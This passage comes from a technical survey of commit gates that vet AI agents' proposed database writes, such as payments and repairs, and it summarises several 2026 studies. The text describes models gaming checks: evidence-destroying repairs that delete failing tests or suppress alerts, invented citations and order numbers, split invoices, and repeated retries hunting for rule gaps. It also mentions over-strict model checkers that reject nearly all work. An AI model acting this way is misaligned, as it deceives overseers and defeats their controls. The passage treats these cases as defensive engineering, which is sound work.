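where both conditions refer to the state after $r$, and the rules in $C$ determine whether the fault is resolved. It follows that no admitted repair can succeed merely by removing its alarm. If the evidence is still in force, the repair hasn't removed it. If the evidence is gone, the gate must have confirmed that the fault is gone too.

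Confirming that a real-world fault has been fixed is the difficult part, and Chang and Geng don't claim that a program can always do it. If no rule can confirm the repair and the repair would destroy the evidence, the gate should reject the proposal or pass it to a person.

The test for "resolved" also must not depend on anything the model can fake when it makes the repair. If the rule for the gap only checks for an entry numbered 43, the model can invent one and clear the alarm, so the rule must require that the entry came from the tool host.

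To test their own implementation, Chang and Geng constructed 20 repairs that destroyed evidence by deleting a failing test, suppressing an alert, cancelling a diagnostic record or hiding a violated condition. A naive repair agent and a workflow system without the rule each committed all 20. *Mnemosyne* rejected all 20 and admitted the eight valid repairs.

The baselines were deliberately permissive, and the researchers interpret the result as evidence that the gate is correctly connected, not as a comparison of systems. The eight valid repairs are informative because a gate that rejected everything would also have stopped the bad ones. The same researchers wrote the rule and the cases, so the test can't show how the rule would handle an unfamiliar way of hiding a fault.

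In the pilot with live models, four configurations submitted 40 responses to disruptions in a simulated job shop. The gate admitted 24 and rejected 16, and no repair that destroyed evidence was committed. This result doesn't show whether any model tried to destroy evidence, or how often.

A second alarm may arrive while a repair for the first is still waiting for admission. For example, if number 57 goes missing while a model is still working on 43, a repair that accounts only for 43 must leave the alarm for 57 in force. *Mnemosyne* keeps a list of all alarms that no admitted repair has dealt with, and checks each new proposal against the whole list. In 12 scripted scenarios that introduced further failures at four stages of a repair, the gate rejected every repair that the new failure had made out of date and lost none of the alarms.

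## How admission criteria are mis-specified

*Mnemosyne*'s gate passed those scripted tests because its rules matched what its designers wanted to prevent. A rule is mis-specified if its verdict on some record differs from the one the rule's author intended. Replaying the verdict doesn't reveal the fault, because the replay uses the same rule.

Finding such a fault requires thinking of a record for which the rule gives a different result from the one intended. The table gives an invented example for each of five common faults.

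| Fault | Intended criterion | Rule as written | Record on which they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing value counts as a pass | The payment is within the approver's limit | Reject the payment if it is above the approver's limit | A payment of 40,000 approved by a new manager whose limit nobody has entered |
| A citation without support | The cited contract contains the payment terms in the record | The record cites a contract that is in the archive | "30 days", citing a contract that says 60 |
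| A limit on each record | One manager alone approves at most 5,000 on an order | Each payment is at most 5,000 | Two invoices for 4,000 on one order, both approved by R. Osei |
| A scope that is too narrow | The company may send this money | The supplier, order and amount are correct | A correct amount going to a bank account that nobody has confirmed |
| A rule that is too strict | Payments for ordered goods cite the order | Every payment cites an order | Norrland Paper's bill for unreturned pallets, which belongs to no order |

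### Missing values

A comparison in SQL can be true, false or unknown. If the manager's limit is missing, "40,000 is above the limit" is unknown. An IF statement in a PostgreSQL function runs its branch only when the condition is true, so this code skips the rejection and goes on to admit the payment:

```sql
IF v_amount > v_limit THEN
  RETURN 'reject';
END IF;
```

The sign of this fault is an admitted payment for which one of the rule's inputs is empty. An administrator can find such payments by joining the payments, approvals and staff tables and searching for missing limits. The repair is to handle the unknown result first:

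```sql
IF (v_amount <= v_limit) IS NULL THEN
  RETURN 'defer';
ELSIF v_amount > v_limit THEN
  RETURN 'reject';
END IF;
```

The drawback is that payments now wait whenever somebody forgets to enter a limit. If the company has been leaving the finance director's limit empty to mean "no limit", everything she approves will wait until somebody enters a value.

Missing values can also cause the opposite error. Suppose the gate admits a payment only if this condition is true:

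```sql
v_supplier NOT IN (SELECT supplier_id FROM ledger.blocked_suppliers)
```

A single row with a null supplier number makes the result unknown for every supplier that isn't blocked, so the gate stops all payments. People will notice the stoppage within the hour, but the missing limit may go unnoticed for months. A NOT NULL constraint on the supplier number column prevents this failure.

### Citations that don't support the claim

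A foreign key can establish that a cited contract exists, but it doesn't compare the contract with the record. The most reliable way to find bad citations is to read a sample of records beside their sources. If many unrelated records cite the same document, those citations are also suspicious, because a model that must supply a valid identifier may reuse one it has already seen.

One fix is to require a pointer to matching text in the contract, as for the total on a scanned invoice. This catches an invented "30 days" if the contract never mentions that period, but it also rejects a correct record if the contract spells out "thirty days". It would also accept a pointer to the sentence "The 30-day terms in the previous contract no longer apply."

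Terms that affect payments are safer if a clerk enters them in a table once per contract and the gate copies them from there. This takes the clerk's time, and somebody has to update the table when a contract changes.

### Limits on single records

R. Osei's limit of 5,000 does little if a supplier can send two invoices for 4,000. This query finds orders on which every payment was within the limit but the total was not:

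```sql
SELECT p.order_no, a.approver_id, sum(p.amount) AS total
FROM ledger.payments p
JOIN ledger.approvals a ON a.id = p.approval_id
GROUP BY p.order_no, a.approver_id
HAVING max(p.amount) <= 5000 AND sum(p.amount) > 5000;
```

A cluster of invoices just below 5,000 is another sign.

To repair the rule, the gate applies the limit to the sum of related payments, but somebody has to decide which payments are related. A total per order misses a purchase split across two orders. A total per supplier and calendar month catches that, but it also stops a manager who legitimately buys paper every week, and it misses 4,000 on 31 October followed by 4,000 on 1 November. A moving 30-day period catches payments split across the end of a month. Totals that cover more payments also require broader locks, so more payments have to wait for one another.

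### A guard that never checked approval

Every rule in a gate can be correct while the verdict covers less than people assume. For example, if a gate checks the supplier, order and amount but not the bank account, it can log "admit", and the payment program may treat this as permission to pay whatever account the record names.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from database maintenance. An AI agent proposes changing a database's structure from version 4 to version 5. The change is safe only if the new structure is compatible with the old one and somebody has approved the change. A *guard*, a check that the target system runs when it commits the change, tests whether the structures are compatible and whether the change has already happened. It doesn't test for approval, so it still passes after somebody revokes approval.

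The researchers then tested guards on a small local service with a SQLite database. They ran 216 episodes covering 12 kinds of task, and some episodes included revoked approvals, outdated data or a change by another process just before the write. With no checks, 20.8% of the episodes ended in an unsafe change. A partial guard inside the write transaction, which did not check approval, reduced this to 13.0%, and a full guard that checked every condition reduced it to zero.

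The full guard's count of zero unsafe changes was close to certain in advance, because the safety score used the same conditions that the guard tested. The more useful result is that 81.0% of the tasks were completed safely with either guard, so the full guard's extra conditions did not reduce safe completion. In the 36 episodes with a last-moment change, the partial guard allowed nine unsafe changes, each involving a revoked approval or another condition that it didn't cover.

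To find this fault in a payments gate, a tester can withdraw each fact the decision should depend on, using a copy of the database. If withdrawing the confirmation of a bank account doesn't change the verdict, no rule checks it. The fix is to add a rule, which may first require putting the fact in a table the gate can read. Until then, the gate should return a narrower verdict, such as "order and amount checked", and the sender should refuse to pay on that verdict alone. The approval screens in Cursor and OpenClaw had a similar fault, because a user's approval covered only part of what the program did.

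### Rules that are too strict

If a strict rule makes the gate wrongly reject the pallet bill for having no order number, the model may resubmit it with order 17, and a busy manager may approve it under that number. The gate then admits the record because it passes every rule, even though the order number is wrong, and the bill uses up money meant for paper.

If a rule requires every bill to cite an order, a model may cite an unrelated order for a bill that has none. Two signs of this are an order that contains unrelated charges and a rejected proposal followed by an admitted one for the same document with a single field changed. The company can fix the rule by adding a payment type for bills without orders, with a low limit and a second approver. However, a model could use this payment type for an ordinary invoice to avoid the order limit, so the second approver has to check that the bill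 really has no order.

Zheng and colleagues used small language models to check proposals. Their first instructions were too strict and led the models to treat any change of version as a failure. They found this in a pilot run and changed the instructions before the main test. But one of the two models, Phi-4-mini, later rejected almost every database migration in the SQLite tests. With the same stored data, only 7% of the migrations finished safely when both models had to approve.

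A low rate of unsafe actions can mean that a gate is too strict. One policy in their main test made no unsafe changes but safely completed only 13.4% of the tasks. A team measuring a gate's errors should look at both false rejections and false admissions.

### Several checks, one outdated source

Suppose two programs independently check R. Osei's approval of a payment, but both read the same copy of the approvals table, made last night. If R. Osei withdrew the approval this morning, both programs will mistakenly approve the payment, and so would a third program reading that copy.

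Zheng and colleagues' main experiment measured how much a second check helps in this situation. It covered 2,880 scenarios with different data faults, drawn from 48 types of simulated task, such as restarting a job or changing access rights. Two small models proposed the actions, and two others checked them. An action could go ahead only if both checks approved it. The researchers varied whether the second check used a different model and whether it read an independent source. The table gives the percentage of unsafe proposals that passed both checks.

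| Data fault | Same model, same source | Different models, same source | Same model, independent source | Different models, independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faults combined | 74.2 | 62.9 | 33.3 | 22.9 |
| The shared source is out of date | 91.5 | 81.7 | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| All sources are degraded | 87.4 | 75.3 | 80.5 | 41.4 |

Adding an independent source reduced the rate by 40.9 percentage points, while adding a different model reduced it by 11.3. Replacing the models with simple simulated checkers whose errors were independent gave a similar result, with 65.9% of unsafe proposals passing when the source was shared and 22.8% when it was independent. The shared data therefore caused most of the problem, and a model-free gate would have the same problem.

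The bottom row of the table shows that when every source was degraded, giving the same model a second source barely helped. Counting sources is therefore not enough without considering how they fail. The independent source was set to lag behind 10% of the time in most scenarios, so the size of the benefit depends partly on the chosen lag rate.

An independent source is useful only if the checker can interpret it. A second test, with questions about financial tables, did not reproduce the benefit. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. The other model, Qwen3-4B, approved 17% of the wrong answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read a correct one.

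If two payment checks never disagree, they probably share a source. To confirm this, somebody has to trace each input back to the system where a person or device first entered it. If both inputs come from last night's copy, the two checks count as one. The fix is for the gate to read the original approvals table inside its own transaction, or to require a reading from another system. The gate then depends on that system being available and has to defer payments when it isn't.

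### Agreement with the producer's own records

A rule can be circular if it compares a new record with older ones that the same producer wrote. Suppose a model keeps notes on suppliers' payment terms, and the gate admits a new note only if most of the existing notes agree with it. If the existing notes are wrong, or the contract has changed since they were written, the gate rejects the correction.

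Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a gate of this kind in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They invented a company with one financial figure and made a false version of the figure by changing one digit. The store began with ten records, of which either one or nine were false, and no records were ever removed. At each of 150 steps, a program picked eight records at random and a language model used them to answer a question about the figure. Without a gate, the program added every answer to the store. With the gate, it added an answer only if most of the eight records agreed.

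The researchers measured the share of false records at the end. When one of the ten starting records was false, the gate helped or made no difference for each of the five models. When nine were false, the gate did harm or was no better than having no gate for every model.

These outcomes follow almost entirely from the rule. If nine of the ten records are false, any eight must include at least seven false ones. The gate therefore rejects the true answer and admits the false one. The store still has only one true record at the next step, so the same thing happens again. After $m$ admitted answers, the false share is

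$$\frac{9+m}{10+m},$$

which reaches $159/160$, or about 99.4%, if all 150 answers are admitted. Starting with one false record, the same reasoning shows that the false answer can never get in.

In a follow-up with three models and seven new sets of starting data, the false share averaged 72.9%, 74.5% and 93.2% without the gate, and above 99% for all three models with it. Without the gate, the models sometimes recovered by giving the true answer even when most of the records they read were false. In one such run, Gemma 3 27B started with seven false records out of eight but gave the true figure in 148 of the 150 steps, and the false share fell from 90% to 6.9%. The gate would have rejected the first of those correct answers.

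Chen and colleagues concede that the agreement of all five models is evidence of a single effect, because the gate made the models' results nearly identical. They tested the gate only with a store whose records were mostly true or mostly false, and they don't claim that stronger gates would fail in the same way. Their code and data are not yet public, so other researchers can't check the results.

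The artificial setting probably also exaggerates the danger. When every record was false, the models copied the invented figure every time. In tests with real capital cities, they copied a false answer 71% of the time for the countries and regions they knew least about and 41% for those they knew best. The method of choosing records also matters. In a test without the gate that began with mostly true records, 53% of runs ended with mostly false records when selection was random, but only 3% did when a search ranked records by similarity to the question.

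*ConsistencyGate* (2026) uses agreement differently and reports better results. It queries a language model several times before storing a fact, so it isn't model-free. In tests on real conversations, it reduced contamination of an agent's memory by 20% to 62%, depending on the model. Repeated queries can expose a guess that varies, but not an error that the model repeats every time. The paper states that consistency is only a proxy for correctness and can't replace authoritative fact-checking.

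The sign of a circular rule is that many of the proposals it rejects turn out to be correct when checked against an outside source. The fix is to check new records against something the producer didn't write, such as the contract. If checking every record is too expensive, the company should check the early ones. Chen and colleagues gave ungated stores 15 guaranteed true records at different times. When these came first, 20% of the runs ended with mostly false records, compared with 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came last, and 47% when there were none. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the order stayed the same in larger tests with more true records.

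### Thresholds that change their meaning

In the same study, Chen and colleagues wrote down their numerical criteria in advance and reported which ones went wrong. Three of these are good examples of mis-specified criteria.

The first error was rounding. An interval was defined by two measured values, 0.30625 and 0.5125, but they were stored as 0.306 and 0.512, so a run at exactly 0.30625 fell on the wrong side of the boundary. In a later set of 220 runs, ten fell in the interval with the rounded values and eight with the correct ones. This didn't change the conclusion, but the same kind of error could change a payment. If a company allows freight charges of 2.5% but stores the percentage in a column without decimals, PostgreSQL rounds it to 3%. The gate then accepts a total of 10,280 on an order for 10,000, although the limit should be 10,250. The fix is to store each threshold once, at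 full precision, and to test values exactly on the boundary.

The second fault was a fixed threshold for a quantity whose range had changed. The researchers counted a run as "captured" if at least half its records ended up false. They then added so many true records that the false share could never exceed 51.6%. No run was captured, but this was not evidence about the treatment they were testing, since a run could hardly have reached the threshold. In a payments gate, an extra check on invoices above 50,000 becomes useless if the company starts buying in smaller batches. A rule that never fails a proposal, or fails nearly all of them, needs review. Reviewing thresholds takes staff time, and each change creates a new rule version.

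The third criterion had no tolerance for noise. It required a rate to fall at every step across five settings, but the rate rose from three runs in 20 to four, so a single run decided the verdict. Exact limits are right for money, where 10,000.01 is more than 10,000. A rule for estimates, such as a delivery weight from an imprecise scale, needs a margin. A wider margin avoids more false rejections but lets the supplier underdeliver by that amount every time.

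### Many attempts against one rule

A producer that keeps varying a rejected proposal may eventually get it past a deterministic gate. Suppose each new version of a wrong proposal has an independent 2% chance of hitting a gap in the rules. The chance that at least one of 50 versions passes is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

The gate itself isn't random, so the 2% describes how often a new version happens to fit a gap. The 64% also relies on the rough assumption that the versions are independent. If all 50 versions name the same unconfirmed account and the account rule is sound, they will all fail. If the model uses each rejection to improve the next version, the chance can be much higher than 64%. This can happen without anyone intending an attack, because a program that tells the model to "fix the error and try again" until the gate accepts a version is effectively searching for gaps.

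A long series of rejected versions before an admitted record is the sign of this problem. A company should limit the number of attempts per source document and then pass the case to a person. With three attempts instead of 50, the chance in this example falls to about 6%. The gate has to count attempts by archived document, because the model could change the invoice number in each version, and should count identical scans as one document. With this limit, some genuine but difficult invoices will reach a person, and a faulty producer could use up the attempts for a valid invoice.

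Limiting the number of attempts to pass doesn't fix a mis-specified criterion. When a record passes after many rejections, someone should check which change got it through and whether that change corrected the record or only satisfied the rule.

### How much a rejection message should reveal

A detailed rejection message helps a model correct a mistake, but it also helps the model find a version that passes without fixing the problem. For example, the message "amount exceeds R. Osei's limit of 5,000" could lead a model to split an invoice for 8,000 into two.

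If a rejection message contains the expected value, the model can pass the gate by copying it. Suppose an invoice names a fraudulent bank account and the rejection message is "expected the account ending in 7702". The model can copy that number into the record and submit it again. The money then goes to the right supplier, but nobody learns about the fraudulent invoice. If the message includes the correct total for INV-2231, 2,500, the model can enter that figure without reading the invoice again, so the comparison no longer tests whether the model read the document correctly.

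A gate can reveal a limit even if it gives only a verdict and no reasons. Suppose a proposal to pay an invoice can't be admitted because the invoice's scan is missing. The gate defers the proposal if the amount is within the limit and rejects it if the amount is too high. By halving the range each time, a producer could find a limit between 0 and 10,000 to the nearest whole unit in 14 attempts, without making a payment. The gate could prevent this by answering "not admitted" in both cases, but then an honest producer wouldn't know whether to wait or to correct the record.

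The best compromise is to vary the detail with the kind of rule.

| Reason for rejection | Message to the producer | Kept in the restricted log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format or an empty field | The field and the required format | The submitted value |
| The amount doesn't match the invoice | "Read the total again" | Both amounts |
| The order limit | The name of the rule and the order | The sum, the limit and earlier attempts |
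| No sufficient approval | "Refer to purchasing" | The approver's limit and the missing condition |
| A different bank account | "A person must review this" | Both account numbers |

Fully explaining a format error reveals nothing the producer couldn't check itself. No important rule should depend on secrecy, since a model may find an approval limit in an email, but there is no reason to include the limit in every rejection.

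Giving a model more information also doesn't ensure that its next proposal will be right. Zheng and colleagues took 192 unsafe proposals, gave the models that had made them another view of the data and asked for new proposals. Of these, 92.2% were still unsafe when the new view came from the same source as the original, and 69.8% when it came from an independent source. The models were small and had only one retry, so stronger ones may do better. The gate still has to check the corrected proposal as strictly as the first, and a proposal that repeats the error should go to a person instead of back to the model.

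## Testing a gate and measuring its errors

A gate can still make errors after a company corrects every rule it knows is faulty. Tests on invented records can find rules that don't work as written, but measuring how often the gate is wrong about real records requires checking a sample of them against the original documents.

### A valid and a violating record for each rule

Each rule needs at least one record that the gate should admit and one that it should reject because of that rule alone. The table gives a pair for each rule, using order 17. Every test starts with 9,500 committed and 500 left on the order.

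| Rule | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Types | An amount of 500.00 | An amount of 499.995 |
| Duplicates | A new invoice number | A committed invoice number with a different amount |
| References | Order 17 with Norrland Paper | Order 17 with another supplier |
| State change | An approved invoice | A disputed invoice |
| Total | 500.00 | 500.01 |
| Dependencies | An approval in force | A withdrawn approval |
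| Conflicts | Two payments of 250 at the same moment | Two payments of 300 at the same moment, of which one should fail |

A test record that violates one rule has to satisfy all the others. If a tester submits an over-limit amount of 600 for a disputed invoice, the gate rejects it because of the dispute, even if the limit check doesn't work. The test should therefore check the reason for the verdict as well as the verdict.

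The conflict test needs two database connections, and the first transaction must stay open while the second one starts. If the tester submits the two payments of 300 one after the other, the gate rejects the second even if it has no lock.

Rules that read other tables also need a test record with a missing input, such as one whose approver has no limit entered. The correct verdict for that record is "defer". This test would have caught the rule that let through a payment of 40,000.

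### Removing each rule

The next step is *mutation testing*, which checks whether the tests can detect faults in the gate. On a copy of the database, the tester deletes one rule from the gate function, runs all the tests, restores the rule and moves on to the next one. At least one test should fail for each deleted rule. The tester can also make smaller changes, such as raising a limit from 10,000 to 100,000 or removing a lock.

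If every test still passes after a tester deletes a rule, either no test covers the rule or something else enforces it. For example, if the tester deletes the duplicate check from the function, the UNIQUE constraint still prevents a second payment. But a producer that retries an invoice now gets a database error instead of the existing payment's number. A test that only counts payment rows would still pass.

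Chang and Geng use a similar method to test *Mnemosyne*. They also run each set of bad proposals through a deliberately permissive system, and treat a result as meaningful only if that system commits the violation. Otherwise, the proposals might have failed for an unrelated reason.

### Replaying stored proposals

Invented records cover only the cases somebody thought of, so the company should also run its stored proposals through the gate again. Every verdict should be the same as before if the rule version is the same. A different verdict means a rule depends on something the gate didn't save, such as the time.

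A replay can also check the log. In *Mnemosyne*, each record contains an item's state before and after a change. The "before" state must match the "after" state in the item's previous record, and a mismatch means the log is corrupt. Each record also includes its format version, so programs can still read it after the format changes.

Replaying past proposals under a new rule version shows which verdicts would change, and a person can review those proposals before the version takes effect. The result depends on which state the replay uses. Suppose the gate accepted the 2,500 payment on order 17 and later rejected an 800 invoice because 9,500 was already committed, and a new rule would have rejected the payment. The invoice still fails if the tester replays each proposal against the state the gate used at the time, but it passes if the tester rebuilds the table from the start under the new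 rules, because only 7,000 is then committed.

Starting with the states the gate actually saw is better because each changed verdict is then due to the new rule, not to an earlier change. Rebuilding the table shows the combined effect better. Neither method can predict what a model would have submitted after a different rejection.

### A trial without enforcement

During a trial period, the new rules run alongside the old ones on live proposals. The gate logs both verdicts but acts only on the one from the old rules. The alert mode that Kalumin and Deshpande propose does this for a single rule. Both sets of rules should run in the same transaction so that they read the same state. The gate also has to catch any error in the new rules, so that the error can't stop a payment.

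The number of violations in a trial can be misleading because one payment can cause many of them. If a payment takes an order over a new, lower limit, the gate still commits it, and every later payment on that order also violates the limit. The team should therefore count the first violation on each order separately. Models also never receive the new rejections during a trial, so the results don't show whether they would correct their proposals or look for a way round the rule.

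The trial should last long enough to include unusual periods such as the end of the financial year. The team should decide beforehand how many false rejections it will accept, because raising the limit is tempting once the rule is ready. If the company has no older gate, people have to keep checking payments during the trial so that the team can compare the new gate's verdicts with human decisions.

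### Rule versions and old records

A company can keep its rule versions in an append-only table. Each row contains the exact text of the function, the settings, the author, the approver, the reason for the change and the time it takes effect. The gate should read the version once per transaction, so that no verdict mixes old and new rules. To restore earlier rules, the company adds a new version with the old text.

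Quadri (2026), in *KYA*, describes stricter controls on such changes. KYA is software that scores how risky AI agents are and lets outside parties recommend new weights for the scores. A recommendation must be validly signed and unexpired. It may make the scoring stricter but never looser than the platform's default. A person also has to approve it, unless the customer has listed that kind of change as automatic. A payments company could similarly let one manager lower a limit but require two to raise it. But a stricter rule isn't always safer, because it can hold up legitimate payments. Quadri concedes that somebody who stole the signing key could still impose excessive restrictions.

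A new version doesn't make earlier verdicts wrong. If the company lowers R. Osei's limit from 5,000 to 4,000 on 1 November, a payment of 4,500 in October was still within the rules. But if the new version corrects a fault, such as passing payments when a limit is missing, the company should recheck every payment the faulty version admitted. It should also recheck payments that relied on a source later found to be wrong. If somebody forged approvals for a week, the company can use the provenance stored with each payment to find the ones affected.

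The recheck should use the state at the time of admission, with the faulty facts corrected. Otherwise, later payments could cause an old one to fail. The result goes into the log as a new entry, and a person decides whether to reverse the payment. Proposals still in quarantine have no final verdict, so the gate should apply the current version to them.

### Error rates for 10,000 proposals

In an invented example, models submit 10,000 proposals, of which 500 are wrong. The gate rejects 90% of the wrong ones and 1% of the correct ones.

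| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 9,405 | 50 | 9,455 |
| Rejected | 95 | 450 | 545 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

The 50 false admissions are 10% of the 500 wrong proposals but only 0.53% of the 9,455 committed records. The 95 false rejections are 1% of the 9,500 correct proposals but 17% of the 545 rejections. A report on a gate should therefore give the numbers of correct and wrong proposals admitted and the numbers of each rejected, because a single percentage can make the same gate look excellent or poor.

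*ConsistencyGate* measures the *contamination rate*, the share of stored facts that are wrong. It calls the share that are correct *admission precision*, and the share of correct candidates that the gate admits *admission recall*. In the example, contamination is 0.53%, precision is 99.47% and recall is 99%. Even a gate that admitted everything would have a precision of 95% and a recall of 100%, so the team also needs to know what share of the wrong proposals the gate stopped.

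The figures also change when the model changes. Suppose a better model gets only 100 of 10,000 proposals wrong, and the gate still rejects 90% of wrong proposals and 1% of correct ones. The gate admits 10 wrong records and rejects 90 wrong ones and 99 correct ones. More than half of its rejections are mistakes, even though its rules are the same. If staff learn that rejections are usually mistakes, they may start approving exceptions without checking them.

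### Sampling the committed records

In practice, the company doesn't know that 50 of its 9,455 committed records are wrong. It can draw 300 of them at random and have somebody check each one. The chance that all 300 are correct is about

$$\left(1-\frac{50}{9455}\right)^{300}\approx 0.20.$$

One time in five, then, the company would find no errors even though the table contains 50.

A clean sample does put a limit on the error rate. If a share $p$ of the records is wrong, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when

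$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

With 95% confidence, the error rate is therefore below about 1%, so up to 94 of the 9,455 records could still be wrong. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after checking a sample of $n$ records with no errors is $3/n$, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 records. The company would need to check about 550 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50 errors.

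An estimate from a sample that contains errors is also imprecise. If two of the 300 records are wrong, the best estimate is 63 wrong records in the table, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 226. Suppose staff have also confirmed that 450 of the rejected proposals were wrong. The gate then stopped between 67% and 98% of all wrong proposals, so the company can't tell from this sample whether the gate is good or mediocre.

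The sample is useful only if the check is independent. Ordinary code should choose the records at random, and the reviewer should work from the original invoice, warehouse count and bank statement without seeing the model's record first. The company can measure the reviewer's own errors by planting some wrong records in the sample. If the reviewer misses a fifth of those, finding no other errors in a sample of 300 means the error rate is probably below about 1.25%, instead of 1%.

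A wrong payment of 40,000 matters more than one of 40, so it makes sense to check every large payment and sample the small ones. The 545 rejections are few enough to review in full.

A program could do some of the reviewing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an evaluator for AI agents that first checks the database with fixed code. It then uses a language model only for criteria such as the quality of communication, and the model can't override a failed check. The evaluator agreed with experts 95.5% of the time. A figure like that would mean little for payments, because a reviewer that approved all 10,000 proposals in the example would be right about 95% of them and find none of the errors.

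### Tests scored by the gate's own rules

Most published results on gates come from tests that count a record as wrong if it breaks the gate's own rules, so the scores don't reflect missing or mistaken rules. This limitation applies to the evaluation of CommitGate and to all nine of Chang and Geng's benchmarks for *Mnemosyne*. The table describes six of the nine, omitting those on evidence-destroying repairs, cancellations and comparisons with workflow software.

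| Test | Permissive systems | *Mnemosyne* |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals from five kinds of producer | Committed 35 invalid proposals | Rejected all 35 and admitted five valid ones |
| 80 simultaneous proposals for a shared capacity | Committed 48 invalid ones without a lock and 36 with a weak lock | Committed only the 32 valid ones |
| Stored obligations that become due and try to change data | Made 12 and 16 unauthorised changes | Turned them into 24 proposals and admitted four |
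| Duplicate, outdated and malformed writes | Stored 64 invalid writes | Rejected all 64 and stored 64 valid ones |
| Four planning and recovery cases | Committed three invalid proposals out of nine | Admitted the six valid ones |
| 60 proposals from producers of different quality | Committed 37 invalid ones | Admitted the 23 valid ones |

Chang and Geng interpret these results as they do those for evidence-destroying repairs, as a sign that the gate is correctly connected.

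The last test also illustrates the authority-separation theorem. The gate admitted eight of ten proposals from a producer that imitated an optimisation program, six of ten from one that imitated a language model, and one of ten from a hostile one. Better producers got more work done, but no producer got an invalid record into the store. All six producers were scripts, so the acceptance rates are not evidence of how real models would perform.

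Chang and Geng also tested the service's web interface with eight batches of 200 requests. Each batch contained 120 valid proposals and 80 that were invalid or tried to bypass the gate. The service admitted exactly 120 requests from every batch.

Two pilots used real models, in four configurations of Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. In one, the models submitted 40 plans before any work had begun. In the other, each configuration responded to the same ten disruptions in the middle of a job, and the gate admitted 24 of the 40 responses. Neither pilot produced an invalid commit. Chang and Geng call the scoring program external because it is separate from *Mnemosyne*, but they developed it themselves and it reads the gate's records. If the gate had admitted a bad repair because no rule covered it, the scoring program would probably have missed it too.

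The pilots also don't show how many of the 16 rejected responses would have worked. Even if an independent reviewer had found no errors in the 24 admitted responses, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 12%, because the sample is so small.

*Mnemosyne*'s effect on speed is easier to measure. Chang and Geng compared two versions of the same program on a local SQLite database, one that only committed records and one that checked them first. With 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 operations, the checks reduced throughput by 6.6%, 5.2% and 6.5%. The growing log had a much larger effect, reducing the throughput of the version with checks from 2,969 operations per second in the smallest test to 555 in the largest. All the operations were valid, and the checks covered only permitted state changes and the current state. A gate that also opens documents or waits for locks will be slower, so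 a payments company has to measure the speed of its own gate.

Quadri tested KYA's four checks on new weights by giving each one input designed to fail it, such as a forged signature or a past expiry date. Over three runs of 100 trials per check, KYA refused the change all 1,200 times. Quadri states that this confirms the checks trigger but doesn't measure robustness against attacks. Because the checks are deterministic, the 1,200 trials are closer to four tests repeated 300 times each, and the repetition mainly helped to measure speed. The trials included no change that should have taken effect, so a program that refused everything would have scored just as well.

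In a separate test, Quadri sent KYA 1,200 hostile prompts from two public attack tools. KYA blocked or flagged 89% of them, but a flag only records the violation and lets the action go ahead. Neither test involved records written by a language model for a database.

### An independently scored test with airline bookings

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on the airline part of τ²-bench, a public benchmark with its own answer key. In this benchmark, an AI agent serves simulated customers and changes a bookings database. The agent receives the airline's policy as text, but the database tools carry out any well-formed request, so the agent can cancel a ticket in violation of the policy without getting an error. Without gates, 78% of the failures left the database in the wrong state with no error message.

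The researchers wrote four gates in ordinary code. Before each write, the gates checked whether the booking could be cancelled, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the agent was changing the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read the record first. The benchmark's evaluator then compared the final database with the correct one, so a gate that blocked correct writes would lower the score.

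GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, completed 29.6% of 250 trials without the gates and 42.0% with them. A repeat with 750 new trials per condition gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gates also made the agent more consistent. It succeeded in all five attempts on 8% of the tasks without them and on 26% with them.

The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. This gain comes from one unrepeated test and has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. GPT-5.2 is also older than the GPT-5.6 Sol model that Santos-Grueiro tested, so the benefit for current models is uncertain.

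For GPT-4o mini, most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate rejected something. The success rate on those 26 tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. This supports the view that the gates caused the improvement.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each rejected write with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a rejection as correct if the reference solution did not include that write. The table includes a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, that they tested but left out of the main set.

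| Gate | Rejected writes | Correct rejections | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Across all gates, 80% of the rejections were correct, but the baggage gate's rejections were almost always wrong. A payments team should likewise count errors for each rule, because an overall rate can hide a faulty one. The audit covers only rejected writes, so it can't show how many bad writes the gates let through.

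The researchers also removed one of the five gates at a time. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. Removing any of the others raised it, even the passenger-count gate, which had made no wrong rejections. These changes were small and had no confidence intervals, so they may be noise. But a correct rejection also doesn't ensure that the agent finds another way to finish the task. In one task, GPT-4o mini repeatedly hit the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

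The improvement depended heavily on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks picked because they were likely to involve violations, it was 30 percentage points instead of 12.4. In a retail test where the tools already enforced the policy, success fell from 40 to 37 of 64 trials, largely because a faulty gate blocked requests that the agent had corrected. A company that tests its gate only on suspicious invoices will overestimate how much the gate helps with ordinary ones.

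Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks, so new tasks would be a better test. They also didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would produce some of the gain. In one task, though, a firmer prompt wouldn't help, because the customer lies about the facts to get a cancellation and the model believes the lie. With the gates, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 completed this task in all 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 without them.

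If a gate crashed, the software allowed the write so that it would not block valid requests. This is unsuitable for payments, where a gate should defer the proposal instead.

### Gates that score usefulness

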